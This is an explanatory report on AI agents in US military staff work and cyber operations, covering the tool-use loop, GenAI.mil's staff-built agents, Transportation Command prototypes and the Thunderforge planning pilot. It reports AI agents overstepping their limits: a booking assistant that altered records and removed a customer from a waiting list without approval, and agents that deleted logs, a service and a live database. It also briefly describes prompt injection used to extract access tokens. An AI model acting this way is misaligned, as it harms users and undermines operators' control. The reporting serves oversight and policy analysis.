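# AI Agents in Military Staff Work and Cyber Operations

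## From chat assistants to agents

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that other software runs in a loop so that it can work toward a goal over many steps by choosing and using tools. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a database search, a script, an email account or a command to a security product. During 2025 and 2026, the US Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) and some allied forces began to move from AI systems that answer questions to agents for office work, operational planning and cyber operations. An answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but a tool call can directly alter a record, send a message or cut a computer off from its network, so it matters how much access the armed forces are giving these systems, and how quickly.

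The military used chat assistants before it used agents. The Space Force at one point told its members to stop using ChatGPT and similar products, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but other parts of the military built their own. Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*, traced the development of two of them, the Air Force Research Laboratory's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT. More than 700,000 people used NIPRGPT during its development and pilot phase, a spokesperson told the news site DefenseScoop. The Air Force scheduled it to close on December 31, 2025, to make way for GenAI.mil, a department-wide site for commercial AI models, according to *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Marine Corps also began to move away from its older products, while the Army kept CamoGPT for research and a separate Army Enterprise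 LLM Workspace for general use, and the Coast Guard kept refining its own assistant, Ask Hamilton.

### How an agent works

A chat assistant generates a text reply from the user's question or document and from patterns it learned in training. This is enough for summaries, translation and general questions, but not for tasks that depend on current data or require action. The model can describe how to update a record, for example, but another program has to update it.

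Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the loop through which a model uses tools. The programmer's software sends the model the user's request, along with a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model replies with either a finished answer or a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. If the reply is a request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies with another request or an answer. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, reaches a length limit or refuses. If the model writes a plan, the plan is more text in the same conversation, and the model can revise it after each new result.

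Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." Other software, which engineers call the harness, stands between every request and every action. It supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory, and it can reject a request, hold it until a person approves, or stop the loop after a fixed number of steps. For most tools, the customer's own software carries out the request. For a few, such as web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the code on its servers, and the customer's software usually receives the result only afterwards. An armed force that buys its models from a company has reason to care where each tool runs, because that determines whose software can stop a call before it takes effect.

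The harness also handles passwords and access tokens. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which code written by the model ran in the same software container that held the tokens. An attacker who planted instructions in something the model read (prompt injection) could get the tokens just by having the model inspect its own environment. Anthropic's engineers moved the tokens to a vault outside the container, and a separate program now fetches them and makes the calls that require them. The model can therefore use an account without receiving its password, which protects the password but still lets the agent do anything the account permits.

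The same engineers found that a harness can go out of date. They had added a workaround because one Claude model tended to finish tasks early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold. The next model they tried did not do this, so the workaround was "dead weight." A team that switches to a newer model may therefore be left with a harness that suits the old one.

### A situation report in three versions

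A military headquarters mostly produces text. A commander's staff collects information from the units below, estimates what an operation would require, drafts alternative plans (courses of action) for the commander to choose from, and turns the choice into orders that units act on. In *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2024, US officers Richard Farnell and Kira Coffey argued that agents could help with most of these steps. They proposed agents that would forecast fuel and munitions shortages, help rank targets, and write the orders for the chosen plan. They thought that having agents write the orders could save hundreds of working hours in every planning cycle.

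The role of software in producing a situation report can change while the text of the report stays the same. Suppose a brigade must send its division a report by six every morning, covering where its units are, what happened overnight, how much fuel and ammunition they have, and what the commander expects next.

In the first version, an officer copies the units' overnight reports into a chat window and asks for a draft in the standard format. The officer corrects the draft, pastes it into an email and sends it. The assistant has only the text the officer gives it, and if it invents a fuel figure, the true figure is in one of the reports the officer just opened.

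The second version is an agent, and the officer types only "draft this morning's report." The model first outputs a request to search the shared folder for overnight reports. The harness runs the search and returns three reports where there should be four. The model then requests a search of the email archive, which turns up the missing report, and a query of the logistics database for fuel levels. Then the draft appears in the chat window. The system has selected what to include from three sources. The officer may have opened none of them, and will find an omission harder to spot than a wrong number. One of the emails could also contain planted instructions, and a search sent to an outside service reveals the query to that service. Still, the agent has changed nothing on the brigade's systems except the text on the officer's screen.

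The third version goes through the same steps, then requests a tool that files the report in the division's reporting system. This is the first time the software changes something outside the chat window. If the draft contained a wrong fuel figure, that is now the brigade's official figure. The next request sends an alert to the supply battalion that one company is running low. Somebody there may dispatch a truck, and deleting the report would not recall it.

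The third version can use the same model as the second, but it needs two more tools and an account with write permission. The Army's chief data and analytics officer said at an industry lunch that speed depended less on having the best algorithm than on how easily the Army could fit agents into its workflow (GovCIO Media & Research, *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration*).

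### Access and approval

The first two versions have an *advisory presence*, meaning they read and answer but can change nothing beyond the text they show a user. The third has *operational access*, meaning it has credentials and a technical path with which it can change something in a live network or operation. This access can range from permission to file one kind of report in one folder to permission to isolate any computer on a base.

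In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote that the privileges an organization gives its agents "directly determine the level of risk." In their invented example, a company gives an agent write access across its file systems so that it can install security patches. An insider tells the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reported a smaller, real case from August 2026 that involved no attacker. An AI assistant altered records in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had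 not approved and the assistant could not undo.

Approval can work in two main ways. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an action before it happens. For example, the harness holds the request to file the situation report until the officer clicks a button. With a *human on the loop*, the action goes ahead while a person watches and can stop it. If that person is busy or asleep, the agent carries on, whereas an agent that needs prior approval has to wait. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prior approval wherever a mistake would cause serious harm, such as for system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

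Four questions therefore tell a reader more about a military system than the word "agent" does:

- What can it read?
- What can it change?
- Who approves its actions?
- Is it planned, in testing or in use?

*Lost in Definition*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared how leading firms define agents and found that they agree on little except some degree of autonomy. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, whereas McKinsey counts them as rudimentary agents. A defense buyer who orders "agentic capabilities" may therefore receive little more than a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than the buyer realized. The paper proposes that agencies classify each system by its role in the workflow (whether it generates options, routes information or executes decisions), by what it may start without approval, and by who is accountable for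 the result.

A system's status also needs careful judgment. A large number of users can mean a popular experiment. CamoGPT had tens of thousands of Army users when Colonel Isaac Faber, a former director of the center that built it, described it as "not an enterprise or fielded solution," in remarks that GovCIO Media & Research reported. A contract or strategy document may also describe in the present tense something that nobody has yet switched on. In June 2025 there was little to assess. Friar and Payne (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, answered an inquiry about the department's use of agents for one of its information centers, and the most notable effort they found was Thunderforge, a planning project whose main contract was three months old. Their search was brief (the center allows four hours for each inquiry), so they may well have missed smaller trials, and they could not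 have seen classified ones. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) cited the same information center for the statement that no known government guidance dealt specifically with agentic AI. The five-country guidance followed in May.

### Commands, networks and authorizations

Operational access mostly means sending and filing in staff work, but in cyber operations it can mean control of the network itself. Responsibility for military networks is spread widely. US Cyber Command, at Fort Meade in Maryland, is a combatant command, a headquarters that directs operations in a region or, in this case, a function. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the command's missions include defending the department's own networks, defending critical infrastructure from foreign attackers, and adding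 cyber operations to the plans of other commands. Four service cyber commands supply its forces: Army Cyber Command, Fleet Cyber Command, Marine Corps Forces Cyberspace Command and Air Forces Cyber.

The operational arm is the Cyber Mission Force, which had 133 teams and around 6,200 people when it reached full capacity in 2018. The Congressional Research Service (2026) divides the teams by task: Cyber Protection Teams defend military networks, Combat Mission Teams conduct operations in support of other commands, National Mission Teams block attacks on the country, and Support Teams provide analysis and planning. These teams are a small part of the about 61,000 military and civilian personnel that GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted in almost 440 cyber organizations, which include Air Force communications squadrons. A "cyber agent" might be used by a team that breaks into foreign networks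 or by one that keeps a base's email running.

In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the head of Cyber Command told a Senate committee about a growing series of AI pilot projects, many with "operational impacts today." Rudd also directs the National Security Agency, one of the agencies behind the five-country guidance, which advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. AI pilots do not necessarily involve agents, but if an agent can act on a live military network, it is hard to see how its task could count as low-risk.

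The Department of Defense Information Network (DODIN), the department's worldwide network, consists of several networks that carry different grades of information. Electronic Design describes the main ones. NIPRNet carries unclassified information, including some with limits on distribution, and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret. The networks are physically separate enough that people who work on more than one may keep a switch on their desk to move between them. This separation limits what an agent can read. An agent on NIPRNet ordinarily has no path to a Secret report on SIPRNet, whatever its instructions, so a brigade with classified situation reports would need the model and its harness on the classified side. NIPRNet's internet connection also exposes an agent there to text that anyone may have written.

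Before a system runs on one of these networks, a senior official must grant it an authorization to operate, a formal decision that its security controls are good enough and that the department accepts the remaining risk. The authorization also specifies what data the system may handle. GenAI.mil's version of Google's Gemini is cleared for Impact Level 5, which includes controlled unclassified information, as Lopez noted in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Agents that staff build on the site run at the same level, and a Pentagon official cited this as proof of "rigorous security controls" in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks*. But an impact level describes how sensitive the information is, so it does not distinguish an agent that drafts a report from one that files it.

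## Agents built by staff on GenAI.mil

The largest published counts of US military agents are for those that staff built on GenAI.mil. The site opened on December 9, 2025 to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promised "intelligent agentic workflows" in its launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). At first, users mainly got a chat window that could also draw on documents and Google Search.

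The department promoted the site heavily. Joint Base San Antonio's account of launch day described posters around the Pentagon and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to the whole workforce. Lopez quoted Hegseth as writing that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day." Within about three months, five of the six armed services had made GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform. DefenseScoop found the department "broadly unforthcoming" about what people were using it for.

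On March 10, 2026, GenAI.mil gained Agent Designer, a Google tool for building agents without programming. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined Gemini on August 31. The department had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The department refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In late August a federal judge called the designation "illegal and baseless," according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

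### Building an agent

*Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of Agent Designer, calls the tool a "no-/low-code platform," meaning that the user describes the agent in ordinary language. According to Breaking Defense, a chatbot in tools of this type helps users work out what they want to accomplish and then writes the agent's code.

Instructors at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma showed an overflow crowd how to build an agent on July 23, 2026. *Tinker workshop draws overflow crowd as Department of War scales enterprise AI* (Highland, 2026) describes their example, an agent that answers questions from one official document, such as the rules on dress and appearance. To build such an agent, a user writes instructions and then attaches the document. The instructions might tell the agent to answer only from the attached rules, cite the paragraph, and say when the rules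 do not cover a question.

For a job with several stages, the builder also gives the agent a sequence of steps. An agent for after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation, might read the participants' notes, sort them by topic and then draft a report in the unit's format. When the agent works well enough, the builder can share it with a team, whose members can use it immediately.

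Highland gives a good reason to want the uniform agent. Supervisors in neighboring squadrons may interpret a long regulation differently, whereas a shared agent could give everyone the same answer and cite its source. But if the builder attached an old edition, everyone would get the same wrong answer. The workshop also used physical fitness standards as an example. The Air Force had recently changed them, and an agent built before the change would keep citing the old standards until somebody replaced the file.

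A central library could reduce this problem. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI office began moving the contents of GAMECHANGER, its search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, into GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini (CDAO, 2026). If someone keeps that collection current, many single-document agents will be unnecessary, and the rest could use the same edition of each rule.

Users can also start with a ready-made agent. Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini AI Agents Across Pentagon Workforce*, an aggregator's summary, lists eight at launch, for tasks such as summarizing meetings, building budgets and checking proposals against the national defense strategy. Parameter, also a secondary source, adds that some help plan operations and estimate the resources required.

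The Pentagon official who spoke to Breaking Defense said some of the most popular agents drafted after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. Commanders use staff estimates to choose a plan, so an office tool was already contributing to operational planning, at least on unclassified networks.

### What the agents can change

All of these tasks produce something for a person to read. Neither Google's announcement nor the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* mentions a tool that would let an agent send an email, file a document or alter a record. The department says that agents can carry out multi-step tasks and take in various data sources. In its most ambitious example, comptrollers, who manage budgets and accounts, can build apps to analyze financial data. Such an app needs permission to read the accounts but not to change them. Breaking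 Defense says that agents can reply to emails and update software, but it is describing agents in general.

On this evidence, the agents that staff build on GenAI.mil are advisory. They read what users give them and any sources the builder has connected, then return a draft. The user decides whether the draft goes any further, and the instructors at Tinker said that users remain responsible for checking it. Both announcements are short and promotional, so they may omit some of the agents' functions.

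It is less clear whether the newer products only draft text or also act in other systems. Grok came with "reusable playbooks" for repeated work, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that employees could use ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, for repeatable workflows such as filling out travel forms. That could mean generating text for an employee to copy into a form, or entering the details in the travel system, which would require an account with write permission. The launch description of ChatGPT Mil fits the first reading better. According to Lopez, it centered on chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (saved versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions), "with additional features sequenced over time." If a later feature connects ChatGPT Mil to email or a records system, agents that now only draft could begin to send messages and file records.

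The department's counts also probably include products that do not choose and use tools as an agent does. The uniform helper answers a question from a single file, as an ordinary chatbot can after a user uploads a document. The department called these products "custom AI assistants" in its launch text. Some probably run through several searches and drafts before they finish, but the published totals do not separate them from saved instructions with a file attached.

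### How many are in use

The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected users to build a handful of agents, but they built more than 40,000 in the first week, according to *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google. By mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, the total was over 103,000, an official told Breaking Defense. The official also reported more than 1.1 million sessions, with about 180,000 being added each week at the time. A session is one use of one agent by one person.

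The agents averaged about 11 sessions each, but the typical agent probably had far fewer, because a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week while a niche one may run only once. At 180,000 sessions a week, each agent averaged fewer than two. If just 500 popular agents drew 200 sessions each in a week, that would leave 80,000 sessions, too few for each of the other agents to run even once. Many of the 103,000 agents were therefore probably experiments that their builders tried a few times and abandoned.

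By the same figures, use appears to have peaked early. The 1.1 million sessions in five weeks average at least 220,000 a week, so the current rate of 180,000 was below the average since launch. Building also slowed, from 40,000 agents in the first week to roughly 16,000 a week after that, if Google and the official were counting the same thing. A slowdown is to be expected after a heavily promoted tool becomes available to millions of people on the same day, and it does not mean that interest collapsed.

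In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cited a post from the department's research and engineering office, which reported 57 million prompts and more than 870,000 agent sessions. That session count is lower than the earlier figure of 1.1 million. A running total cannot fall, so either the post used older data or the two offices count sessions differently. Chat appears to be the main use of the site, since agents would account for half of those prompts only if the average agent session contained more than 30.

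The AI office's GAMECHANGER announcement of June 26 said users had built "hundreds of thousands" of agents. Four days later, Stanley was still saying more than 100,000, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. Google's sponsored page gives a later total of over half a million, though Google has a commercial interest in the figure. None of these counts shows how many agents people opened in the past month, which would better indicate how many the department depends on.

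The user figures have the same weakness. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that one and a half million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). Three months later his deputy, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the site at least once and about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026). The next day, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week. Stanley had already cited 1.7 million in June, so Mazol may have been repeating an old number.

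Far fewer people have had training. Particle.news reported that about 26,000 had completed it when the site had 1.2 million users. A better-attested figure comes from Michael, a senior official, who said on the record in June that 50,000 people had signed up and that there was still a waiting list. That is about 3 percent of the users at the time, and some of those who signed up may not have finished the course. Most people who build agents have presumably learned by trying.

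### Lost staff and routine work

Officials defend the spread of agents mainly by saying that the department has fewer people and just as much work. It eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly 10 percent of its civilian workforce, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. At a conference in April 2026, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the research and engineering office, said that the department had lost "some really, really good people" and that the war with Iran (Operation Epic Fury) was adding to everyone's load. His main example, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, was a report to Congress that a depleted team wrote with GenAI.mil in about a week and called its best in five years.

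Michael gave a similar example, an annual report to Congress that would take 200 staff hours without AI and five with it. Savings that large are plausible for a document that mostly assembles other documents. But both stories come from officials who promote the platform. Glassman did not identify the report in the first story, and the people who judged it so good had written it themselves. Glassman also said that the gains would not necessarily have "cold, hard metrics", any more than they had when word processors replaced typewriters. In June, Fortune (2026) noted that fewer than half of the department's employees were using the technology and that the quality of the work was still an open question.

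The loss of staff also weakens human review, which is the main safeguard. If agents only draft, a wrong figure does harm when a reviewer fails to catch it, and good reviewers know the subject well enough to notice what is missing. Some people with that knowledge took the resignation offer. In Michael's example, someone has five hours to check a report that used to take people 200 hours, during which they would have read much of the source material. GAO found that the department had no plan to review the effects of its job cuts, so it will have trouble telling whether AI has made up for the lost staff or hidden the effects of losing them.

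### Governing the agents

Michael compared the rules for GenAI.mil to those for a web browser, saying that employees can misuse either one and that policies forbid it. The comparison fits a person asking a chatbot a question better than it fits an agent that somebody builds and shares, because colleagues may rely on the agent without knowing what instructions or documents it uses. Military staff also change jobs often. An agent that drafts a unit's weekly report can stay in use after its builder leaves, and the next person may not know that one of its sources is out of date.

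To govern such agents, the department would need to know at least who owns each one, what data it uses, who relies on it and when anyone last checked its output. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, an intelligence security official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The official was speaking about agents across the department and worked outside Agent Network, the targeting project that the article mainly covers.

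The Pentagon responds that controls on the platform cover everything built on it. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense pointed to the platform's authorization to operate and to a framework with "clear operational boundaries." Robert Malpass, a deputy in the AI office, praised a test and evaluation team that was working on how to assess the safety and reliability of workflows that use AI. Relying on platform controls makes sense for protecting data. But an authorization can take up to two years, according to Stanley, so the department cannot have authorized 103,000 agents separately in five weeks. The platform's approval is therefore weak evidence that a given agent produces accurate reports.

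The department has few people to examine these agents more closely. In 2022 it made an office responsible for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Even a full staff of ten could not examine 100,000 agents one by one, but it could examine the few hundred most used if it had a list of them.

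The risk from abandoned agents depends on what they can do. Skeptics cite Kiro, an agent at Amazon Web Services that reportedly deleted a software service to rebuild it and caused a 13-hour outage. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One about a company whose agent wiped a live database. Both agents had permission to delete things, but the launch announcements for Agent Designer don't mention such a permission. An abandoned agent that only drafts does nothing until somebody opens it, and the worst it can produce then is a bad document. The risk would increase if the department gave existing agents tools for sending or filing before establishing who owned them.

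Mistakes in some drafts could also do more harm than mistakes in others. Edwards reported that the department is testing agents that would automate parts of the authorization process itself, and Stanley said that generative AI could write much of the compliance paperwork. A senior official would rely partly on that text to decide whether other software may run on a network, so a mistake in it could lead the official to approve an insecure system, even though the agent itself would change nothing on the network.

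By September the department was reconsidering how it integrates agents and maps the workflows they belong to, Stanley told the conference that Harper covered. Stanley was concerned about computing capacity and said that, with AI "getting put into everything," the department needed models of the right size for each job. A limit on computing power might lead the department to retire unused agents, which would make the others easier to track.

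### Transportation Command's prototypes

While office staff were building agents for themselves, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world for the rest of the military, had specialists build tools for its operators. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the command moved data scientists and engineers from its analysis center, who normally worked in another building, onto the floor of its operations center. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, described the arrangement to Vincent (2026) in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Operators brought problems to the specialists, who had 24 hours to deliver a basic working version and then improved it as comments came in. The specialists produced roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks.

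One of them was for the commander's political advisor, who was receiving hundreds of pages of State Department cables. The tool collected the cables as they arrived and summarized the ones likely to affect the command's work, such as those about access to bases or restrictions on flying over a country. It also generated reports and answered questions.

Another bot went through a day's data on aircraft movements and cargo. Each morning the commander, General Randall Reed, could ask what had happened in the last 24 hours and within about 15 seconds get a summary that included how many movements had been late. Four or five people used to spend hours preparing the same information.

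The specialists built and connected everything in the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software US forces use to combine intelligence and operational data. Maven already links its records to the real aircraft, equipment and facilities they describe, so a new app could use live data without a separate connection to each source. This gave the bots access to much more data than a GenAI.mil agent with a few uploaded files, and the cable tool kept looking for relevant material without being prompted. In Samuelson's examples, the bots all produced summaries, reports or answers, and none rerouted an aircraft or changed a cargo order. By that account the tools were advisory, although they were used during a war and some are still in use.

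Staff have more reason to trust the bot that counts late flights than the one that summarizes cables, because they can check the count against the movement records. The cable tool selects cables by relevance, and if it leaves out one in which a government closes its airspace, the summary will still look complete. To find the omission, the political advisor would have to go back to the cables, which the tool was built to make unnecessary.

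## Thunderforge and agents for operational planning

Thunderforge is meant to help commanders decide what to do next, in plans that can cover a whole theater of war, whereas Transportation Command's tools report what happened over the past day. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave the prototype contract to Scale AI, a San Francisco firm that prepares training data for AI models and builds software around them. According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Scale and its partners build the agents, Microsoft supplies language models, and the defense company Anduril connects Scale's models to the modeling and simulation tools in its Lattice platform. The first customers were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, whose staffs plan for war with China and Russia. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war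 planning in Europe and Asia* reported that the government did not disclose the contract's value.

Most public information about Thunderforge's progress since then comes from Scale AI. In January, the company's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) described it as a prototype, with testing "underway" at both commands. In July, a discussion paper that Scale wrote for NATO still called the company's US systems "piloted." In October, the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized a Breaking Defense item about a new Scale eBook, which described the technology as deployed and in use across both commands. That could mean that planners now rely on it, or only that the pilot has continued.

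Official statements leave Thunderforge's status unclear. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that the Pentagon's AI office was developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative with European Command and supporting a supply-planning tool at Indo-Pacific Command. He did not mention Thunderforge. The omission is weak evidence of trouble because Thunderforge belongs to DIU rather than his office, but both commands were clearly pursuing other AI projects too. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported that the Pentagon also raised a separate agreement with Scale from $100 million to $500 million that month. That agreement covers data sifting and decision support in general, so the increase shows demand for Scale's products but not that Thunderforge works. The safest description of Thunderforge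 in late 2026 is a pilot at two headquarters. None of these accounts mentions a plan that either command wrote with it and then approved.

### From mission analysis to orders

US joint planning has seven steps. After a higher authority asks for a plan, the staff analyzes the mission, develops several courses of action, wargames them and compares them. The commander approves one, and the staff writes it up as a plan or an order. Scale says a theater-level plan can take up to two years and small changes can take months. DIU wanted software for most of this process. Its requirements, listed in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, ranged from summarizing documents to wargaming options and drafting orders.

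**Mission analysis** establishes what the higher command wants, what forces and supplies are available, and what limits apply. Staff officers need unit readiness reports, the locations of possible targets, transport timetables, stocks of ammunition and spare parts, and the load limits of bridges and seaports. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* reports that they spend hundreds of hours collecting this information from incompatible computer systems. An agent can search the systems it can access, extract figures from written reports and draft a summary for the staff. The next step uses the facts and assumptions from mission analysis, so a mistake can spread. If the summary omits a bridge's load limit, every course of action may send tanks across that bridge.

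The next step is **developing courses of action**. Scale has published little about how Thunderforge does this, but the Army Research Laboratory has documented a simpler system in detail. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from military doctrine, a written objective, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and map coordinates. Within seconds the model returned courses of action, each with a name, a short explanation and a command for every friendly unit. Each command was either to move to a point, fighting anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. A user could ask for changes in ordinary language before approving the result. The commands were in a format that a simulator could run directly.

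**Wargaming** tests each option against the enemy's likely reactions. Scale expects agents to save a lot of time here. The department has hundreds of simulation models, but most need specialists to load the data, run the model (sometimes for days) and interpret the output. As a result, staffs often drop wargaming first in a crisis. With Thunderforge, a planner asks a question in ordinary language, and an agent runs a simulation and summarizes the results. Other agents can then change some of the inputs and run the simulation again. One of the first simulations in the system is SAFE-SiM, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which models operations from the seabed to space faster than real time.

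Scale AI writes of testing hundreds of thousands of variations, but in a shorter article it said that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight, and the January paper says that updating plans from live sensor data is "not yet a capability." Leaving out the specialists also has a drawback, because they know which conditions a model can represent. A planner working alone might accept a result presented with confidence by a model that assumes every port stays open. In a smaller exercise, at least, people can check a model's assumptions about the enemy. A photograph in Hauck (2026), *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, shows student officers at the Army's staff college meeting in November 2025 to review and validate the enemy reactions that an AI system had produced.

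**Comparison** sets the wargame results side by side, with the advantages and risks of each option. An agent can draft the table, but its recommendation depends on what counts as success. COA-GPT's simulator awarded ten points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and deducted ten for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit therefore leaves the score unchanged, and civilian deaths and fuel use do not affect it. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, similarly objects that scores based on casualties and territory can favor plans that wear down both sides, and that they leave legal limits untested.

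**Orders** come last, and DIU asked for software that could draft them. Scale says language models already handle planning paperwork easily and that it has focused Thunderforge on harder work, such as developing courses of action. The two tasks carry different risks. Poor drafting can misstate a good plan, but if the plan itself is bad, a well-drafted order can make it easier to carry out.

The commander formally approves one course of action, but agents first make many smaller choices, such as which reports to read and which simulations to repeat. The commander therefore has much less control over which options are presented than over the final choice. In 2025 Scale promised that its agents would work "always under human oversight." By 2026 it was arguing that keeping people in the loop slows forces down and that commanders should move "on the loop." For planning, it still expects the commander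 to choose among the options.

### Where a plan becomes an order

A plan leaves the planning software when someone issues it to the people or systems that will carry it out, a point that is easy to identify in air operations. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), follows the 72-hour cycle US forces use to plan a day's air missions. Late in the cycle, planners finish the master air attack plan, which assigns aircraft and weapons to targets and sequences the missions. An older Air Force system, the Theater Battle Management Core System, then converts the plan into an air tasking order. The order specifies what each unit will fly and when, including call signs, radio frequencies and refueling times, in a rigid format that other computers can read.

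An agent that produces the master plan but has no account on that older system can only advise. If it can load the plan and draft an order, a person still has to release the order. If it can also release the order, it has serious operational access, because crews and bases will begin to act on what it sends. Scale's descriptions of Thunderforge include tools for querying data and running simulations, but none for releasing an order.

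Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that a future planning system could connect to the Navy's Tomahawk software and trigger the preparation of missile mission packages. This would not launch any missiles, but specialists elsewhere would begin work on a plan that the commander might not yet have chosen. A planning agent with that connection would therefore need limits on what it can request from other units, as well as on what orders it can issue.

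The same study shows how the 72 hours are spent. The software it proposes does not exist as a complete system, though parts may be in development.

| Stage | Hours before missions begin | Main work | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Turn the commander's guidance into direction for air forces | Outside the study |
| Target development | 60–36 | Agree on a ranked target list, mostly in spreadsheets and slides | Keep one current list for every command |
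| Choosing weapons | 48–18, together with allocation | Match targets to weapons and aircraft, often by contacting units | Collect information; planners still choose |
| Allocation | 48–18, together with choosing weapons | Fit aircraft, crews, tankers and escorts into one plan | Generate a schedule in minutes |
| Order production | 18–12 | Fill in details and produce the orders | Generate drafts for review |

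Some of the delay comes from outdated copies of planning data. If one headquarters moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list while another works from yesterday's spreadsheet, aircraft could bomb a protected site. A shared database would reduce that risk with or without an agent.

Changing the plan is also difficult, because the target list locks 36 hours before missions begin and adding a target after that can mean reassigning aircraft, tankers and escorts throughout the plan. According to a firsthand account in the study, this repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a few dozen suddenly urgent targets had to wait three or four days. Software could work out the resulting changes and show planners which missions they would have to give up.

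Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that allocation, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, might take a few hours including review, but they do not calculate a new length for the whole cycle. If allocation took four hours and order production took one hour instead of six, the cycle would be 13 to 19 hours shorter, or 53 to 59 hours in total, before any savings in target development. That would be useful, though much less dramatic than a plan in seconds. People would still have to set objectives, choose weapons and review the schedule, and units would still need the 12 hours between receiving the order and beginning the missions.

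Much of the saving would come from optimization algorithms rather than language models. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare allocation to delivery scheduling at FedEx, UPS and Amazon, which depends on such algorithms. An agent could explain the results or call a scheduling program as a tool, but the program would do most of the allocation. In the study, language models have only narrow roles, such as preparing versions of an order that foreign partners may see, partly to limit the harm from invented details.

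Its other case, ammunition for Army artillery, involves similar work. Planners forecast what guns and launchers will fire, collect stock reports, place an order and arrange delivery. The reports cover up to 72 hours ahead and have a reputation for gaps and errors. The Maven Smart System already holds the planned targets, so the researchers propose adding data on stock levels, transport and road conditions. The software would then keep a draft ammunition order up to date until a commander decided to send it, and would produce delivery plans in minutes.

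In both cases the researchers expect getting access to data to be harder than writing the software. Much of what planners need is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats. An agent may handle messy files better than older software, but it still needs access to them. Thunderforge would have the same problem on a larger scale because a theater plan depends on records from many services and countries.

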